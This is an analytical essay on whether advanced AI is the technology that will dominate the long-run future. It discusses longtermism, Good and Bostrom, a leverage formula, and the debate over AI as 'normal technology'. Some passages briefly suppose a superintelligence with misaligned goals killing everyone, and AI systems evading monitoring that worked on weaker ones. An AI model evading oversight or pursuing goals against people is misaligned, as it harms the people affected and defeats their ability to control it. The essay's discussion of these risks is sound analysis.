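# Working on the technology that will dominate the future: the argument, its conditions and its application to advanced AI

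## The argument and the steps needed to test it

People who want to do as much good as they can with a career or a donation are often advised to find the technology that will do most to shape the long-run future and work on that. Those who give this advice today nearly always mean *advanced AI*, that is, AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The advice comes mainly from effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most efficient ways to improve the world. By the late 2010s, quite a few of them had moved, or were thinking of moving, into AI safety and governance.

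Two definitions make the advice precise enough to check. The *long-run outcome* is how well things go over centuries or longer, not only for people alive now. A *dominant technology* is one whose course explains most of the difference between good and bad long-run futures. Caring about the long-run outcome does not obviously mean that someone should work on the dominant technology, and most of the difficulty in the argument lies in that step.

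### Garfinkel's three premises

The clearest short statement of the reasoning comes from someone who doubted it. Speaking at an effective altruism conference in London, Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, reconstructed an "intuitive argument" for working on AI from three premises:

1. The future matters most. If an act has effects that carry forward to later generations, it is likely to be ethically more pressing than an act that affects only the present.
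2. Technology is likely to make the world very different, just as it has over the past thousand years.
3. Among the technologies likely to make especially large changes, AI stands out.

The conclusion is that working on AI gives a person unusual influence over the future. Garfinkel saw considerable merit in all three premises but rejected the inference, because a technology can transform the world without giving its early workers any way to steer the result.

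The opening premise is that if an act has lasting effects, those effects matter a great deal. This doesn't imply that anyone can perform such an act now. A world can also change greatly and still end up the same way whatever people do beforehand.

That opening premise is a form of longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a more demanding thesis, that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the future beyond about a century from now. Recorded history covers 5,000 years, but a typical mammalian species in humanity's position would have over 200,000 years left, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is 10^14 future lives, based on ten billion lives a century for a million years.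 They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, since even a small credence in space settlement or conscious software greatly raises the average. On the restricted estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. This calculation adds up everyone's welfare, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. Many philosophers reject that approach, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that their thesis also holds under several weaker assumptions.

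### Good's last invention and Bostrom's deadline

The idea that one invention might matter more than all the others is older than effective altruism. Its classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

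He added the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* and a Gizmodo article both end the quotation just before this proviso. This is unfortunate, because without it the passage reads only as a prediction about how far machines will outstrip people, and readers miss that the outcome might be good or bad.

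Good returned to the subject several times, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects the passages. In 1959 Good wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was arguing that even a small chance of an early arrival justified discussion, because the repercussions would be enormous. This is already an argument from expected value, in which a small chance of a very large effect can matter more than a near-certainty of a modest one. In 1982 he suggested that people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve philosophical problems, including those of ethics.

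In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turns a related thought into career advice. *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes the passage at length. Bostrom treats a discovery as making information available earlier, so its value is only the value of having that information sooner. If somebody else would have proved a theorem five years later, the first proof gives the world five extra years of knowing it, which for much of pure mathematics is of very little benefit. Superintelligent machines, or people with enhanced minds, would also answer the deep questions of mathematics and philosophy better than anyone can now. Bostrom therefore suggests postponing some of those questions and working instead to make it more likely that competent successors will exist to take them up. In a conversation with Johnathan Bi, Bostrom said that the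 idea of philosophy having a deadline came to him in his late teens.

In a footnote, Bostrom limits the suggestion to some of the best minds, at the margin, and says that it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity wherever it leads. The suggestion also mixes two reasons for preferring AI. AI *undercuts* other work if it makes that work useless, and AI work *outweighs* other work if it merely does more good. Bostrom's remarks on the eternal questions are closer to undercutting, while the arithmetic about future lives concerns only outweighing. A cancer researcher might accept that AI safety outweighs her work and still deny that AI undercuts it, since her patients need treatment before any superintelligence arrives.

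Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is broadly right but raises a puzzle about the measure. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem, on the same day. If they worked independently, and the proof would have taken another ten years had neither group worked on it, then their individual contributions add up to zero, because each group's proof would have arrived that day without the other. Yet together they brought the proof forward by ten years. Zero may be the right answer for one person deciding alone, provided the others will go ahead regardless, but it is plainly wrong for a movement deciding where to send fifty people. Advice of the kind examined here is usually addressed to movements.

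### The premises that are missing

An advocate has to add five claims before Garfinkel's conclusion follows.

The technology must dominate the future, which is a stronger condition than being important. Electricity changed nearly everything. It is a *general-purpose technology*, one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. But it is much less clear that the good and bad futures open to people in 1900 differed mainly in how electricity developed.

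Next, it must still be possible to change how the technology turns out. A process shows *path dependence* when its final state depends on earlier choices or accidents that could have gone otherwise. If all the likely paths of development lead to the same machines under the same sort of control, early workers can change who builds them first, and perhaps when, but little about the outcome.

The change must also last. The obvious worry is what Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis: the expected difference between one act and another may shrink so fast with time that effects in the near future count for most. They accept this for some decisions but describe a situation in which it would not hold. A persistent state is a condition of the world that, once entered, can be expected to last for an extremely long time. Suppose there are at least two such states, one much better than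 the other, and the world is in neither but may enter one in the foreseeable future. Someone who can now change the odds would have an influence that does not wash out. Human extinction is the clearest example of such a state, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that permanent rule by a superintelligent machine would be another. Entering a persistent state is a case of *lock-in*, an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely.

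Someone who can alter the far future also needs to be able to tell whether a change would make it better or worse, or they have no reason to act. Bostrom uses "crucial consideration" for an idea that could overturn a plan, for instance by showing that an apparently helpful intervention does harm. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to his book, he responds by favouring projects that look good across many scenarios and moral views, and that yield a lot for the effort.

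Finally, one more worker must achieve more on this technology than elsewhere. This depends largely on *neglectedness*, or how little work a problem already receives, which matters when the first workers achieve more than later ones. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their case for strong longtermism, and they are not sure the view would still hold if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best long-term projects.

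These claims work together, and a rough formula shows how. *Leverage* is how much one more unit of work changes the long-run outcome in a direction that can be foreseen. As a first approximation:

Leverage = V × Δp × s × (2q − 1)

V is the difference in value between the good and the bad result. Δp is how much the work changes the probability of its intended result, s is the probability that the result lasts, and q is the probability that the intended result is the better one. The last factor is q − (1 − q) because we assume that a mistake about direction does as much harm as success would have done good.

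Suppose that a dominant technology decides 100 points of value and a lesser problem decides one point. A career spent on the technology shifts the odds by one in 100,000. The result has an even chance of lasting, and the worker is 80% sure of the direction. Her leverage is 100 × 0.00001 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.0003 points. A career on the lesser problem shifts the odds there by one in a hundred, with the same even chance of lasting and 95% confidence about the direction. Its leverage is 0.0045 points, fifteen times as much. But if the career on the technology shifted the odds by one in a thousand, its leverage would be 0.03 points, almost seven times that of the lesser problem. The numbers are invented, but the pattern isn't specific to them. Dominance is only one factor in the calculation, and establishing it doesn't establish the others. If q = 0.5, the leverage is zero however large V is.

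Three terms make the argument more precise. *Significance* is how much value a feature of the world adds per unit of time, *persistence* is how long the feature lasts, and *contingency* is what share of that duration is due to a given act. A technology can score very high on significance and persistence but low on contingency. It will then have a large and lasting effect on the future, but no particular person's work will have made much difference to what that effect is.

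### The strong version

Some longtermists go well beyond Garfinkel's reconstruction and argue that hardly any future is AI-neutral, so nearly everyone who wants to help the far future should work on AI, whatever their training. They want humanity to survive and the things people value, such as knowledge, wealth and happiness, to grow as fast and as early as possible. Small differences in a growth rate compound, much as small differences in the infectiousness of covid led to very different epidemics. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, bears on both aims. It might have goals that conflict with human ones and kill everyone, or it might have different goals and turn out benign. If its goals matched human ones, it could speed up the growth of the things people value.

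Advocates of this version have replies to most objections. If nobody can give such a machine the right goals, they say, people should work to stop it from being built. If it will have the right goals by default, people should make sure that good institutions will control it, and then speed up its development. Lack of technical skill is rarely an excuse, because the field also needs managers, writers, donors and people with political influence. Advocates also think no other danger is nearly as serious, since a pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so they see little sense in spreading effort across several problems.

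This version of the argument has some appeal, but it does not establish that no future is neutral. Its own list of possibilities includes a superintelligence with the wrong goals that does no great harm. The claim therefore depends on a judgment that this middle case is unlikely, and that judgment needs separate support.

The appeal to growth is also doubtful. A higher growth rate makes an enormous difference while growth continues, but if growth eventually meets a ceiling, the main effect of growing faster is to reach the same ceiling sooner. *Maximizing long-term impact*, by the pseudonymous Squark, uses rough figures to compare speeding up progress with improving the odds of a good long-term scenario. A lifetime of excellent work could hardly bring progress forward by more than a century, which is worth about 100 years of an advanced civilisation. Raising the probability of a good scenario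 by 1%, over a horizon of 14 billion years, is worth 140 million years. One percent is a wildly generous figure for a single lifetime, but on the same horizon improving the odds is worth more than speeding up progress whenever the improvement exceeds about one in 140 million.

A more troubling problem is that the replies recommend opposite actions, though both keep AI at the centre. One is to stop AI development if the right goals are impossible to instil, and the other is to speed it up if they come by default. Someone who does not know how hard the problem is therefore learns that AI matters, but not whether to stop it or speed it up. In the formula, V is very large, but q may be close to one half.

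Testing the argument also requires deciding what counts as work on AI. Preventing a nuclear war, for example, affects whether, when and how anyone builds advanced AI. If that counts, the advice to work on AI excludes rather little. If it doesn't, the advice may be wrong for a specialist in nuclear policy who could reduce more danger by staying in that field.

### The argument for people who care about the next few decades

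Many people do not share the longtermist premise. Some doubt that anyone can foresee effects centuries away. Others hold a person-affecting view, on which an act can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone, so creating additional happy people brings no moral gain. For a reader who cares mainly about the next few decades, the argument no longer requires the change to last for ages, but the stakes are smaller and it matters far more when the technology arrives.

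Greaves and MacAskill's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the argument remains without future lives. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as human extinction within the century, and that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such cases. Each $100 then lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which saves 100 lives in expectation if 10^14 future lives are at stake. The same amount spent on mosquito nets against malaria, their benchmark for the best near-term giving, saves 0.025 lives at about $4,000 a life. If only the eight billion people alive today are counted, $100 spent on AI risk saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third of what the nets save.

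On these cautious figures, the near-term case narrowly fails. It succeeds once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 0.3%. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%, and at that level AI work saves sixteen times as many present lives as mosquito nets. These inputs are uncertain, since Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind, and a catastrophe late in the century would come after many people now alive had died of other causes. But the calculation does show where the disagreement lies. A longtermist with 10^14 lives at stake can overstate the value of AI work by a factor of 4,000 and still prefer it to nets, while a person who counts only the living has to get the risk and the cost roughly right.

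Concern for living people can also change what someone wants from the technology. Bostrom's 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence sets aside future generations. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that he compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where the operation may kill the patient but the disease will do so if untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, so living people would gain more from a machine that could cure ageing if it came sooner. Under a fairly wide range of assumptions, Bostrom still finds that a pause would be useful, though usually a short one. Longtermists have reason to be far more patient, because for them a few decades' delay matters very little compared with a small reduction in extinction risk.

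### Five decisions

Anyone who wants to use the argument, or to check someone else's use of it, must make five decisions. They have a natural order, because a clear negative answer early on can make the later decisions unnecessary.

1. Judge whether the technology will dominate the long-run outcome, and not merely be large, profitable or widely used. If it will not, it may still deserve work for ordinary reasons.
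2. Find out whether early work can change the result. The course must still be open, the change must last, and the worker must have some grounds for knowing which direction is better.
3. Compare the work with the alternatives, for one additional person or dollar and not for the field as a whole. AI may undercut some of the alternatives, outweigh others, and do neither to the rest.
4. Decide when to do it. This calls for a *timeline*, a probability distribution over the date at which advanced AI arrives. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared work on preventing hostile AI with work on overpopulation on Mars. That is an objection about dates, and a person could accept it while agreeing that AI will one day matter more than anything else.
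5. Choose the task. "Working on AI" covers building it faster, slowing it down, making it safer and writing laws for it, and these can pull against one another. One option is *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down all of them.

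## Judging whether a technology will dominate

Someone who says that AI will dominate the future may mean that it will change the world more than anything else does, or that good and bad futures will differ mainly in how AI turned out. Only the second claim makes AI a dominant technology, but the two are easy to confuse. If a technology will transform daily life in much the same way whatever anybody does, knowing in advance how it will turn out doesn't help anyone predict whether the future will be good.

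### A measure of dominance

Statisticians have a measure of how far one thing explains the variation in another, and it fits this case well. Let V stand for the value of the long-run outcome and T for the course that a technology takes. Then:

Share explained by T = Var(E[V|T]) / Var(V)

Var(V), the variance, is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean, weighted by probability. E[V|T] is the value a person should expect knowing only how the technology turned out. If that expectation would change a lot depending on T, then T explains a lot of the variance.

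Suppose a technology, T, is equally likely to go well or badly. Futures are worth 100 points on average if it goes well and 20 if it goes badly. The overall mean is 60 and each group's mean is 40 points from it, so the variance that T explains is 40², or 1600. Wars, politics and luck produce a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, which adds a variance of 20², or 400. T therefore explains 1600 out of 2000, or 80%. If both groups averaged 100 points, T would explain none of the variance, however much it changed the world.

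How much of the difference between possible futures a technology explains depends on the odds as well as the gap. Someone who is 99% sure that the technology in the example will go well, or 99% sure that it will go badly, should say that it explains only about 14% of the difference, because little doubt about it remains. So nobody can consistently believe both that AI explains most of the difference and that its outcome is practically settled. An unlikely disaster may still deserve a great deal of work, since the leverage formula uses the gap of 80 points, which does not depend on the odds.

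Because variance squares distances from the mean, rare and enormous futures can account for nearly all of it. If the example also includes a 1% chance, independent of T, of a future worth 10,000 points, perhaps because people settle other stars, the technology's share falls from 80% to less than 0.2%. This is awkward for longtermists, whose estimates of the number of future lives differ by ten orders of magnitude or more. Two of them could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether it dominates if only one of them counts space settlement.

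The formula also measures prediction, not causation. If sound institutions would make both AI and everything else go well, news about AI would be an excellent guide to the future even if AI had little effect on it. Anyone using the formula should therefore ask whether the two averages would still differ if only the technology's course changed.

### How many worlds the phrase covers

The answer for AI depends on what T includes. Magnus Vinding points out that "a future dominated by AI" covers a vast range of worlds (*What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, 2022). The AI might be machine-learning software, brain emulations (working copies of human brains that run on computers), or people who stay in charge and gradually add implants and gene technologies until most of their intelligence would count as artificial by present standards.

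"Dominated" can mean just as many things. AI could hold most of the power in an elected government, or it could hold total power, limited only by the laws of physics. Vinding notes that even the government of North Korea falls well short of absolute power. Different kinds of AI could also rule different places in different ways, particularly if settlers spread so far through space that they lose contact with one another.

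A broad definition makes the claim of dominance easier to defend but less informative. Adding detail to T can never lower the share of the variance it explains. Suppose that half of the futures in which AI goes well are democratic, with an average of 115 points, and half are autocratic, with an average of 85. If T records only whether AI goes well, it explains 80% of the variance, as before. If T also records which kind of government AI serves, it explains 86%. With enough detail, T would include the whole of history and explain all of the variance. Anyone who claims that AI will dominate should first settle what counts as AI's course, and use equally broad definitions for its rivals.

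Vinding mainly objects to moving quickly from "AI will dominate" to the view that technical safety research aimed at a sudden takeoff is the best way to help. AI could come to dominate over many decades or even centuries, and he argues that such slow scenarios might offer a better chance of success. AI could also dominate without power being concentrated in one system. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether rapid growth would happen inside one system or across a whole economy of machines, and Vinding sides with Hanson, who expected the latter. He adds that anyone hoping to influence the single system that takes over would first have to identify it, and could easily choose the wrong one.

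He thought sudden change was unlikely, partly because of trends in computer hardware and economic growth as of 2022. The evidence has changed considerably since then, but his conceptual point doesn't depend on those trends and still holds.

### How earlier candidates fared

Nobody keeps a complete record of claims that some technology would decide the future, so their success rate is unknown. Three well-known forecasts are still instructive, partly because they went wrong in different ways.

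In "The Future of Man", published in *The Atlantic* in March 1951, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would hold a monopoly of the major weapons. By 2000, none of these had happened, and several countries had nuclear weapons.

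Russell's forecast failed, but he may still have been right that nuclear weapons dominated. To say that a technology dominates is to make a claim about the range of possible futures, and we observe only one of them. Someone who in 1951 put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 30% would have had good reason to think the bomb was the main thing separating good futures from bad ones, and the fact that no catastrophe followed would not have shown that she was wrong.

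Russell was wrong to give almost no weight to the possibility that rivals would stay armed for fifty years without a general war. Leaving out middle outcomes inflates the share of the variance that a technology explains. If the technology in the earlier example has a 60% chance of a middling result worth 60 points, with the remaining probability split equally between 100 and 20, it explains 62% of the variance instead of 80%. The strong version of the argument for AI similarly omits a middle case.

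*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. The list includes home computers and pocket telephones, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge which innovations had arrived on time. The panel judged that fewer than half had overall, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributed the higher rate in those fields to long, steady trends of falling costs and rising capabilities.

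This record offers some encouragement to people who forecast AI, since AI belongs to the field in which extrapolation worked. But the panel checked only whether each innovation existed. A home computer and an artificial moon count equally on the list, so a forecaster could have got every item right without knowing which would matter. Judging whether a technology will dominate requires forecasting its social effects, and a more recent case shows that someone can predict the technology well and still get those effects wrong. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, two of his critics call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, and say he has conceded that those about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction.

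### Nanotechnology, the candidate that did not arrive

The closest precedent for the present argument about AI is molecular nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. He expected assemblers to bring great material abundance and to repair the body cell by cell, but warned that they might destroy life on Earth if they copied themselves out of control. If he was right, the future would be far better if people controlled assemblers than if they didn't.

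Thoughtful people took molecular nanotechnology seriously for decades. In an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in 2008, the median participant gave a 5% chance that weapons made with it would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for superintelligent AI was also 5%.

No panel has scored Drexler's forecast item by item, so we can judge it only by whether assemblers exist and what reviewers think of their feasibility. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the assemblers' manipulators would be too large and too sticky to place atoms as required. Drexler replied that his designs did not depend on such manipulators, and that enzymes already do something comparable. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems might reach. *A Survey of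 the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), published 36 years after Drexler's book, still describes the technology as undeveloped and its feasibility as unclear.

This shows how the share changes when the technology might never exist, though it isn't quite a refutation, since assemblers may yet prove possible. Suppose assemblers have a 10% chance of arriving in time to matter. If they arrive, futures average 100 or 20 points with equal chance, and if they don't, futures average 60. Assemblers then explain 160 of the total variance of 560, or 29%. That is a lot for a technology with such poor odds, but well short of most of the difference. People who found Drexler's two futures vivid were probably inclined to overlook the possibility that assemblers wouldn't arrive.

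This doubt has mostly been settled for AI, because capable systems already exist and keep improving. It remains for superintelligence, the form of AI on which most claims of dominance depend.

### What AI can do, and how much of its own research it does

To apply the test to AI, a person needs the average value of the futures in which AI goes well, the average value of those in which it goes badly, and the odds of each. Nobody can measure these, but there is evidence on whether a wide gap between the two averages is plausible.

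Clarke and Whittlestone reviewed how AI might affect science, conflict, power, collective reasoning and human values over the very long run, and found ways it could do good and ways it could do harm. AI might speed up biology enough to eliminate disease, but it might also help people with little expertise engineer a pathogen. It might help states reach agreements they can trust, or find the hidden launch sites on which nuclear deterrence relies. Clarke and Whittlestone say the size, duration and direction of these effects are all far from clear. In the formula, large effects of uncertain direction produce a high share. Some of this is double counting, though, because a war that starts when AI exposes a missile base is also a nuclear war. Counting it under AI raises AI's share without settling what prevention should target.

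All of this depends on AI becoming much more capable, and some observers have quickly changed their minds about how soon that will happen. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that early in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and that by November he expected it by 2030. He points to progress in domains where answers are easy to verify and expects AI research to progress the same way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel (2026) grants that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. He calls it totally wrong to conclude from a system like GPT-6 that it can automate all white-collar jobs. His forecast rests on what AI can do for AI research, which is a much narrower claim about present systems.

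Vendors' demonstrations need careful reading. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, noticed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt or the code, and it had not checked whether the agents copied existing software, although toy operating systems are a common undergraduate project. They still count the episode as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck.

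In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures matter because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

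Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, denies that the figures show that an intelligence explosion is close. The highest level on Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. His main analogy is programming, where many companies and teams have more or less reached the point at which AI writes all of their code, yet still need programmers. They ship software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He thinks AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and that the work left between those tasks will be the bottleneck. He also cites what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists produce more while science as a whole advances more slowly.

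There is a little direct evidence for this bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan, who counts this study as his own group's research, thinks such weaknesses in creativity and judgment might disappear in the near future and does not base his argument on them.

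The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple model, a loop sustains itself when each unit of improvement leads to at least one more. Naam's estimate would then mean that each unit now leads to between 0.1 and 0.2 of another, so the whole chain adds only 11% to 25% to the original gain, which is useful but far from an explosion. The estimate could soon be out of date, however, because the loop may strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. Naam also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. Patel, by contrast, cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic, as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding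 up progress at the frontier.

### Normal technology or not

The best-known case against treating AI as exceptional is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still seemed pretty abnormal. Narayanan agreed that AI would be transformative and said the change would take decades.

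They argue that a new capability takes time to have its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and better models remove few of them. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice but needed more than two decades, because each round had to be safe on real roads. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when used in hospitals.

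The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies point by point to Narayanan and Kapoor. On diffusion, it argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The paper treats AI companies, governments and armed forces as the most important adopters, and argues that the usual barriers hardly apply to the companies because they face little regulation and are very good at using AI. The Project expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years of 2025, and thinks a superintelligence could then help remove the other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

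The two sides disagree about what the adoption figures show. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. It also cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could take a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. That seems right, and it limits what the low figures can show. But most of these figures are about two years old, so neither side should rely heavily on them.

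More recent economic evidence gives the normal view more support. Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observed in May that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in occupations that looked easy to automate. But Thompson thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because it acquires harmful abilities that its developers did not foresee.

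In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Slow diffusion therefore delays most of the benefits but gives much less protection against misuse. Instead of slow diffusion, their case for safety relies on whether defenders gain more than attackers from a given capability, and on making society resilient. An estimate of AI's share based only on employment statistics will mainly cover futures in which AI goes well.

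The sides also disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that auditing and monitoring can keep AI under control without a breakthrough in giving it the right goals. The AI Futures Project agrees that these measures are valuable while AI is near human level, but expects them to fail against far more capable AI, much as ordinary computer security fails against a determined intelligence agency. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the worst futures are unlikely, which lowers AI's share.

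This dispute is only partly about dominance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human choices could lead to radically different futures with AI, which is compatible with AI's course explaining a great deal about the future. They also don't try to predict what comes after a world in which AI is far more advanced than today. They compare their position to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when preparing for an industrial world would have been useful but trying to predict computers would have been futile. This limit is sensible for policy advice, but it means their analysis doesn't address most of the period that longtermists care about.

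A person who can't decide between the two views can still use the formula. Suppose, with the same even odds and remaining standard deviation of 20, that futures average 70 points if AI goes well and 50 if it goes badly on the normal view, and 100 and 20 on the abnormal view. Whether AI goes well or badly then explains 20% of the variance on the normal view and 80% on the abnormal one. The average is 50% for someone who thinks the views equally likely, and still 32% for someone who gives the abnormal view only a one-in-five chance.

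These inputs are invented, but they suggest that AI is currently the strongest candidate for a dominant technology, because even a modest credence in the abnormal view gives it a large share of the difference, and the evidence from 2026 makes a credence near zero hard to defend. It is less clear whether AI explains *most* of the difference. That depends on how likely recursive self-improvement is and how bad a failure would be, which neither benchmarks nor user surveys settle.

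### Observations that would favour each side

Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan says the framework holds unless a discontinuity of that kind occurs. The pace of AI research is therefore the most informative thing to watch.

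| What to watch | Favours the normal view | Favours the abnormal view |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after AI companies automate most research tasks | Capabilities improve at about the old rate because people remain the bottleneck | Yearly gains grow several times larger |
| The delay between a new capability and its economic effects | It stays at years or decades, even in firms that are keen to use AI | It shrinks to months across several industries |
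| Forecasting and persuasion | Trained teams with simple tools keep level with AI | AI beats the same teams by a wide margin |
| Monitoring of more capable systems | Auditors keep finding failures before they cause serious harm | Systems regularly evade monitoring that worked on weaker ones |

The row on forecasting and persuasion comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's explicit predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think trained people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit there, because forecasters have improved considerably since the 1980s. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says both predictions are already false or soon will be.

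Narayanan and Kapoor count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability, so a fair test would have to specify in advance which tools the human team may use. Otherwise, AI's success could count as a success for its human users.

It also helps to match the measure to the technology's stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much a tool improves people's work, early adoption with surveys, and the changes that come last with economic indicators. A high benchmark score is poor evidence of a model's effects so far, even though it is good evidence of what the model can do.

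### Signs of a bad judgment

The most common mistake is to treat attention or investment as proof that a technology will dominate. Investors pay for what they expect to sell, and a technology can be immensely profitable without changing the odds of a good or bad future. Nuclear weapons do affect those odds, yet they have never had a commercial market. Government spending can mislead too. The United States announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and has since spent tens of billions of dollars under that name. Most of the money went to work on very small structures in materials, electronics and medicine, and hardly any went to the molecular assemblers Drexler had forecast. Anyone who judged by the budget would have wrongly thought his forecast was coming true.

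User numbers also mislead. A widely shared chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that social networks grow slowly because they are of little use until other people join, and that Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. The chart measures curiosity about a free product, which is very different from the technology's effect on the value of the far future.

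Sceptics also make mistakes. One is changing their minds about the whole subject after a single product. Many readers became more sympathetic to the view that AI is a normal technology when GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a misunderstanding, because the argument for that view assumes that capabilities may well keep advancing rapidly. Another mistake is treating a risk as zero until someone has measured it. The AI Futures Project recalls the economist Tyler Cowen's description, in early March 2020, of two camps on the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the growth in cases, while the other trusted that most of the world rarely changes very quickly. That is usually a good rule, but it fails when one development makes an unusual difference.

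Vividness is harder to guard against. Vinding suspects that people who work on AI risk repeat one story, and its vocabulary of takeoffs and transformative AI, until the alternatives no longer come to mind. A simple check is to write down the middle outcome, and the outcome in which the technology never arrives, before estimating anything else. It also helps to do the same calculation for at least one rival cause, such as engineered pathogens or a war between great powers, because someone who has estimated only AI's share can't tell whether 50% is remarkable. Causes interact, so their shares need not add up to 100%, and two causes can each explain more than half.

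## Checking whether early work can change the long-run outcome

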